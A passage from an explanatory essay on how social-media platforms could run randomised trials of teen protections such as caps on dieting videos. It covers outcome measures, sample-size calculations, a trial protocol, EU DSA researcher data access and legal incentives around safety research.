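The National Academies committee's concern for teenagers who depend on online support applies most strongly to broad restrictions. Linda Charmaraman, a researcher who did not work on the report, told Purtill that sweeping limits on young people should wait for more conclusive evidence. April Thames, a psychiatry professor at UCLA, was more worried about waiting and wanted some restrictions on what adolescents see. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, because limiting some posts usually takes away much less than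 limiting access.

Even a cap could do serious harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it cuts enough teenagers off from support to do 10 units of harm instead of 1. The cap's expected harm rises to 1.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) and the break-even probability to about 24%. At p = 0.3 the cap is still worthwhile, but its expected gain falls from 1.4 to 0.5. At p = 0.2 the cap would have been worthwhile with only 1 unit of harm, but now its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

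The platform can reduce this risk by exempting posts that a teenager searches for and posts from accounts she follows. If the exemptions lower the harm averted from 8 to 6 but remove the chance of the larger loss, the expected gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The exemptions won't help a boy who has never heard of the group he needs, so the platform could also recommend a few reliable support services outside the cap.

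The right cap also depends on the theme. Isolated teenagers may be among the worst off too, and posts about living with depression are more likely to help them than more weight-loss tips are. Meta's settlement covers personal distress and personal weight in the same clause on repeated exposure, but a platform has good reason to set a looser limit for distress.

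## Experiments a platform could run on its own feed

The break-even calculation needs estimates of the harm a protection prevents and the loss it causes, and for most changes to a teenager's feed nobody has measured either. A platform could measure both with its own A/B tests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can also leave a small change in place for much longer than researchers can keep people off a platform.

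### Choosing the comparison

The most direct test changes the ranking weights for randomly chosen users. For example, the platform could halve the weight on watch time for one group and leave it unchanged for another. It could test a cap on dieting videos at the same time by applying the cap to a random half of each group, so that every user contributes to both comparisons. Testing whether the two changes work better together takes about four times as many users.

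This test can't separate the effect of seeing different posts from that of spending more or less time on the app. The groups also share a recommender that keeps learning from everyone, so a girl in the new group still gets a feed based on predictions trained mostly on people in the old one. Those predictions might change if the whole platform switched.

If a company already expects a protection to help, it can give it to all teenagers in a random order. A quarter might get it now, and the other quarters after four, eight and twelve weeks. Until the last group gets it, the company can compare teenagers who have the protection with those still waiting. It has to compare them in the same week, because exams and holidays also affect how teenagers feel. This schedule misses any effect that takes longer than twelve weeks to appear.

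Meta could use this design now. Its settlement gives it until late February 2027 to start interrupting repeated exposure on Facebook. If it turned on the interruptions for one random group after another before then, it would meet the deadline and learn what effects the interruptions have.

To test an optional tool, such as a button that resets the feed, a platform can leave it open to everyone and send a reminder to a random half of users. Suppose the reminder raises use of the tool from 2% to 12%, and the reminded group ends up 0.005 SD better off. Dividing 0.005 by the ten-point rise in use (0.10) gives a benefit of 0.05 SD for those who used the tool because of the reminder. Detecting the 0.005 SD difference between the groups takes about 628,000 people in each.

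The result applies only to people whom a reminder can persuade. It also assumes that the reminder has no effect of its own, but a girl who reads "Is your feed getting you down?" may put her phone away without touching the button. The wording also matters legally in Europe. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) tell platforms to present feed options equally and not to nudge users towards a feed based on profiling. A company could follow that advice by varying when it sends a neutrally worded reminder.

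To measure peer effects, the platform has to assign whole schools or friendship groups to different conditions. It can learn more by capping nobody in some schools, half the pupils in others and everyone in the rest. If uncapped pupils in the half-capped schools do better than pupils in schools with no caps, they are benefiting from the caps on their friends. The design is weaker when pupils have friends at other schools. If 40% of pupils' friends go elsewhere, even the fully capped schools will show only part of the effect of capping everyone.

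Measuring some effects requires an even larger experimental unit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare social media to a power grid. A surge in demand at a few substations causes no blackout because the rest of the grid compensates, while a surge at many causes a blackout everywhere, including at the substations the experimenter left alone. In both cases, substations with and without the surge look alike, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that surges are harmless. Creators' responses could mislead a feed experiment in the same way. If a cap covers 1% of teenagers, fitness influencers have no reason to change what they make, but if it covers all of them, they may stop making diet videos or disguise them. A platform could look for this by introducing the cap in some countries or languages first, though with so few units it would have to rely partly on before-and-after comparisons.

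Long-running comparisons can detect effects that build slowly. But if more unhappy teenagers drop out of one group than the other, those who remain are no longer comparable, even though the original groups were. Keeping teenagers unprotected for a year also raises the same objections as TikTok's holdout. A platform can avoid most of these objections by comparing two levels of protection, such as limits of two and four dieting videos in any twenty.

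It should also randomise people who have only just joined, since a cap might prevent a problem that it can't undo in established users.

### Choosing what to measure

The main outcome should be a validated well-being survey, meaning a set of questions whose scores researchers have checked against other evidence, such as clinicians' assessments. The five World Health Organization questions used in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would be suitable. But well-being also depends on school, family and other things, and a feed may change it only slightly. In the 2020 election research, changes to the feed altered what people saw but hardly changed their attitudes. A platform should therefore also measure the steps between a change to the feed and any change in well-being, starting with what teenagers see. If a cap on diet videos doesn't change what a girl sees, we can't use her unchanged well-being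 score to judge whether those videos harm her.

The first step is to count exposure, such as how many dieting videos each person sees in a week, which the platform can do for everyone without a survey. But it must not use the same classifier to enforce the cap and to measure the result. Suppose a girl sees 100 dieting videos a week, the classifier recognises 70, and the cap reduces those to 10. The platform's count falls by 86%, but she still sees 40, so her real exposure has fallen by only 60%. The gap grows if the recommender fills the empty places with dieting videos that the classifier misses. To catch this, people who don't know which group a feed came from should label a random sample of its videos.

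*Fixing Recommender Systems*, a 2023 briefing by the digital-rights campaign group epicenter.works, says platforms tune their moderation classifiers to avoid flagging innocent posts, which means missing harmful ones. That makes more sense for removing posts than for capping how many are shown. If the classifier mistakes a cooking video for a diet video, the video only uses up one of the two places allowed by the cap, so the platform can accept more false alarms.

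A platform testing a cap should also report what share of dieting videos it had labelled before anyone in the trial watched them, because safeguards can act too late. In Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, Laura Edelson, who studies platforms' safety features at Northeastern University, discusses why filters fail to block harmful posts before young users see them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar problem with notes that users attach to misleading posts. The notes reduce sharing considerably once they appear, but most of the sharing has happened by then.

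Sleep-time use is the number of minutes a teenager spends in the app during normal sleeping hours. The company can measure it from its own records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But a girl who closes Instagram at midnight may open TikTok, so the platform should also ask a smaller group for their bedtimes or for the total screen time their phones recorded. Meta will need to measure different hours in most American states, where its settlement closes the apps from midnight to 6 a.m.

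To measure regretted use, a platform can ask teenagers at the end of a few randomly chosen sessions whether they wish they had spent less time on the app. Their answers are closer than watch time to what they would want on reflection. But the answers also include regrets that have little to do with the feed, such as losing an hour the night before an exam, which is another reason to compare randomly assigned groups in the same week.

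To measure bad experiences, the platform should ask a random sample of teenagers whether, for example, they received an unwanted sexual advance or saw posts encouraging self-harm in the past seven days. Counting in-app complaints is a poor substitute, because a company can reduce complaints by making the button harder to find. The survey should also ask whether teenagers found useful advice or people in a similar situation, so that a trial of a cap measures any benefits lonely teenagers lose as well as the harm it prevents.

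Time spent and daily use can't substitute for any of these. A 3% fall in watch time under a cap could mean that teenagers are going to bed earlier or that they are bored all afternoon. The ranking formula also maximises engagement, so a test based on engagement would fail any protection that works by making the app less compelling. The results should still include engagement as an estimate of what the protection costs the company.

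### Teenagers who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Random assignment doesn't solve this if the feed affects who answers.

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of 1,000 teenagers each include 100 who are distressed. On the ordinary feed, 10 of the distressed teenagers and 180 of the others answer the survey, so about 5% of the answers come from distressed teenagers. The capped feed doesn't change anyone's distress, but it makes distressed teenagers a little more willing to answer, so 20 of them respond, while the number of other respondents stays at 180. Distressed teenagers now give 10% of the answers, and the platform would conclude that the cap had nearly doubled distress, when it had changed only who replied. Surveying ten times as many people would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

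The best remedy for missing survey answers is to get more of them. Researchers can offer payment and contact people by text or email, which also reaches those who have stopped using the app. They can then pick a random tenth of the people who still haven't replied and try much harder to reach them, by telephone if necessary, to see how they differ from those who replied earlier. Researchers should report each group's response rate next to the result. If it is 60% in one group and 45% in the other, readers should give the survey less weight than the exposure counts.

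### How many teenagers a trial needs

For a trial with two equal groups, the number of answers needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect, known as 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

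| What the trial should detect | Assignment | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A change of 0.05 SD in well-being | Individual | About 6,300 |
| A change of 0.02 SD in well-being | Individual | About 39,000 |
| A change of 0.05 SD in well-being | Schools, 50 pupils surveyed in each | About 12,400, from 250 schools |
| A change of 0.02 SD in well-being | Schools, 50 pupils surveyed in each | About 78,000, from 1,550 schools |
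| A fall from 2.0% to 1.8% in a rare outcome | Individual | About 73,000 |

Assigning whole schools rather than individual pupils roughly doubles the sample needed, because pupils at the same school resemble each other and each extra answer from one school adds less information than an answer from a new school. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, and the table assumes it is 0.02. With 50 pupils per school, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.98. Surveying 500 pupils per school instead would bring in ten times as many answers but less than twice as much information, so a platform with money for a larger survey should spend it on adding schools.

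The last row uses a different formula, because the outcome is a yes or no:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.018 × 0.982) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000

A fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would spare 20,000 of every ten million teenagers the experience. Few academic studies of teenagers could detect a fall this small, but a large platform could if enough people answer. At a 30% response rate, it would have to invite about 240,000 people per group.

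Enrolling only the teenagers a change is likely to help reduces the required sample far more than any statistical refinement. Suppose a cap helps only the 5% of teenagers whose feeds are full of dieting videos, by 0.2 SD. The average effect across all teenagers is then 0.01 SD, and a trial open to all would need about 157,000 answers per group. A trial that enrolled only that 5% would need about 400 per group. Asking the same questions before the trial also helps. If the first and second scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first reduces the required sample by 36%.

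### A protocol for a cap on repeated exposure

A platform could test a limit of two posts about dieting or body shape in any twenty that the app recommends. The count would carry over when someone closes and reopens the app. The limit would not apply to searches, posts from accounts the teenager follows, or a short list of recovery services. These figures are illustrative, but a platform would have to set its own before enrolling anyone.

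The platform would first test the cap for four weeks on users aged 18 to 24 to look for faults, such as the recommender replacing diet videos with something worse. It would then recruit users aged 13 to 17 who have had an account for at least a month and for whom dieting and body-shape posts made up at least one fifth of recommendations in the past two weeks. The cap would cut that share by at least half.

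**Consent.** A parent would have to consent and the teenager would have to assent, which means agreeing to take part although she is too young to give legal consent. If the platform invited only eligible teenagers, every parent would learn from the invitation what their child had been watching. The platform should therefore also invite a random sample of other teenagers to take only the surveys. An ethics committee could let 16- and 17-year-olds join without a parent's consent if asking for it might put them at risk.

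The platform would state plainly in the invitation that half the eligible participants will wait twelve weeks for the cap. Eligible teenagers who decline, or whose parents never reply, would get it straight away. This protects people who ignore the invitation, but it also gives anyone who badly wants the cap a reason to refuse. The volunteers may therefore be less troubled by their feeds than other eligible teenagers.

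In Europe the platform would also need a legal basis for handling the data. The EDPB accepts that the duty to protect minors can provide one if the platform shows the processing is necessary and proportionate. It adds that this duty alone doesn't justify permanently storing a user's estimated age. Running the cap might meet the necessity and proportionality requirements more easily than analysing survey answers about mood, so the consent form should cover the research separately.

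Teenagers who report suicidal thoughts or treatment for an eating disorder in the first survey would not be randomised. They would get the cap and an offer of help at once, and researchers would follow them separately if the teenagers agreed. The trial would therefore provide less evidence about the people who may need the cap most, but leaving them to wait for it would be hard to defend. The platform would keep posts that break its rules off both groups' feeds.

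Researchers would randomly assign the remaining 18,000 to two equal groups, one getting the cap immediately and the other after twelve weeks. If 70% answer the final survey, each group would provide 6,300 answers, enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. The main outcome would be the World Health Organization well-being score at week twelve, before the second group gets the cap. Participants would know about the study but not which group they were in, and a cap is far harder to notice than a missing app, so expectations should distort the answers much less than they do in trials of quitting. To check this, researchers would ask participants at the end to guess their group.

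After week twelve, everyone would have the cap. The platform could then move a randomly chosen half to a looser limit of four posts in twenty for a year, which would allow a long-running comparison without leaving anyone unprotected.

**Stopping rules.** The software would switch on the cap for anyone in the waiting group if these posts made up more than 50% of their feed for three days in a row. A clinician would contact anyone who reported suicidal thoughts in a later survey. The analysis would still count these people in their original group, because moving the worst-affected teenagers out of the waiting group would make waiting look safer than it was.

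A monitoring board would also compare the groups once, at week six. It would end the waiting period early if the capped group was doing better by a margin that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. The board would need less evidence to withdraw the cap if that group was doing worse, with a threshold of one in a hundred. Both thresholds are stricter than the usual 5% because testing twice at that level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 8%.

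The board should include a statistician, a psychiatrist who treats adolescents, a parent and at least two people under 20. The company would fund it through an independent body and could not dismiss its members. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) supports this caution by noting that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on their products for decades, and that the soda industry funds and spreads distracting accounts of sugar's effects on health.

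Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would preregister the trial by publishing the outcomes they will measure, the definition of a dieting post and the planned analysis in a public registry. The company would have to let them publish the results, whatever they were, within six months of the last survey. It would have 30 days to point out personal data or trade secrets but could not veto publication. Vetted outsiders could then repeat the analysis. Other platforms would benefit too, since many already use protections with no scientific evidence behind them, according to *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*.

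The platform would also register its decision rule. In this version, it has decided beforehand that 0.05 SD is the smallest benefit that would justify hiding the posts.

| 95% confidence interval for the effect on well-being | What the platform does to the ranking formula |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Makes the cap a permanent constraint and tests a limit of one post in twenty |
| Includes zero and reaches 0.05 SD or more | Keeps the cap and repeats the trial with more people |
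| Includes zero and stays below 0.05 SD | Loosens the cap to four posts in twenty |
| Entirely below zero | Removes the cap |

With 6,300 answers in each group, the interval extends about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. The platform would make the cap permanent if the estimate were 0.06, run a second trial if it were 0.02, and loosen the cap if it were 0.01. Regardless of the estimate, if the share of teenagers who say they found help or support in the app fell by three percentage points or more, the platform would have to widen the exemptions before keeping any version of the cap. The rule excludes watch time, so a fall in engagement could not end the cap.

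### Evidence at the speed of the product

Recruitment, twelve weeks of waiting and six months for publication add up to about a year, and by then the feed may have changed. Amy Orben and the Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias think the whole process of producing evidence is too slow for this industry. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies do harm.

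A University of Cambridge summary describes a cycle in which companies put too little money into safety research, leaving the work to independent scientists who lack data and funds. Good causal evidence then arrives late or never, governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias says some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to safety without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

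They mainly propose testing protections while researchers are still gathering evidence of harm. Scientists often have to show that a product causes harm before anyone lets them test a fix, but testing the fix also provides evidence about harm. For example, if capping dieting videos makes teenagers feel better, the videos were probably harming some of them.

Orben and Matias call the amount of evidence needed to begin such a test "minimum viable evidence". Panels of the public, of affected communities or of experts sitting as a "science court" could set it. The requirement would be lower for a company that obstructs independent research and hides its own safety testing, which would somewhat reduce the incentive to avoid looking for harm. Someone would have to define obstruction, because a company could hand over millions of useless files and say that it had cooperated. The lower requirement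 would apply only to starting a test, so it would demand much less of a company than a lower requirement for a permanent limit.

They also propose public registries of harms, like those for polluted waterways and car crashes. Matias objects to telling people to mistrust their own experience for lack of evidence "when that evidence is not being compiled". Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which discusses the same proposals, adds that many people never realise technology has harmed them because they can't see how it treats anyone else. A registry would be more useful for choosing what to test than for measuring harm. If hundreds of parents reported that resetting the feed worked for only a day, a platform could measure that within a month. The reports alone can't show how common a harm is or what caused it, since a news story may bring in a thousand in a week and contented users have nothing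 to report.

### What outsiders can ask to see

European law gives researchers some access to platform data even when a company doesn't volunteer it. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask the largest platforms directly for data that is already public, such as posts. Since 29 October 2025, those who pass stricter vetting can also apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public.

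The second route matters most for feeds. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They may study systemic risks in the EU or whether a company's protections against those risks work. The regulator has 80 working days to approve a request or explain why it can't, and it can take longer if it gives a reason. A company can ask for changes, but commercial secrecy normally justifies extra security, such as making researchers work inside a closed computer system, rather than an automatic refusal.

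Researchers may be able to obtain the results of platforms' past experiments. Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA* found that a draft of the detailed rules mentioned A/B tests, and it predicted that companies would resist on grounds of privacy or intellectual property. The European Commission adopted the final rules as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Regulators can separately require a company to explain the design and "testing" of its recommender, according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

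Researchers have to specify which data they want, but outsiders may not know what data exists. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this a "data standoff". Companies should publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. Researchers could at least start from the questions in the epicenter.works briefing, which include how much weight each kind of behaviour carries, how pressing "not interested" affects the ranking, and whether people who choose a date-ordered feed spend less time on the platform.

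*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research under Article 40. Researchers have struggled to get access even to public data. The Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that partly concern this access, and it issued similar preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta at the same time. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, calls Article 40 "helpful, but not a perfect solution".

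Even with better compliance, Article 40 would only let researchers request data, not run experiments. If no platform has tested a cap of two posts in twenty, researchers have no result to request. They can compare teenagers whose feeds happen to differ, but those teenagers probably differ in other ways too. A regulator could get stronger evidence by asking a platform to show that a protection works through a randomised test, then letting vetted researchers check the data.

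### When research becomes evidence in court

A company's lawyers may advise against all of these experiments. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can demand a company's internal documents, which is how Project Mercury became public. If a study has a 30% chance of finding harm, and such a finding would add $200 million to what the company pays in later cases, the study adds an average of $60 million in legal costs, on top of the cost of running it.

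One remedy, which has precedents in American law, is to limit how plaintiffs can use safety research. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make such improvements. The rule often doesn't cover the study that led to the improvement. Hospitals have broader protection. They can report errors to patient-safety organisations and keep those reports out of most lawsuits, though the patient's medical records remain available to the court.

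A similar privilege for platforms would have a serious drawback. If one had existed in 2020, the public might never have learned about Project Mercury, and school districts would have lost some of their best evidence. A company could also label every embarrassing document as safety research.

Under a narrower protection, courts could refuse to let a trial's results increase punitive damages if the company preregistered the trial, published it on time and followed its decision rule. Injured users could still use the published results to sue for compensation. A company that stopped a study early and kept the findings to itself would get no protection. The most damaging documents in these cases tend to suggest that staff knew of a problem and the company left it alone. A company that had publicly committed to act on the result would be less likely to create such documents.

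Legislators could instead make the research compulsory. If every large platform had to test its protections for minors, no company would stand out for running a study, and any company that avoided one would face a penalty. In the example above, that penalty would have to exceed $60 million to change the company's decision. The law would also need to set a minimum size for the trials, such as enough answers to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, and give the outside board the final say on their design.
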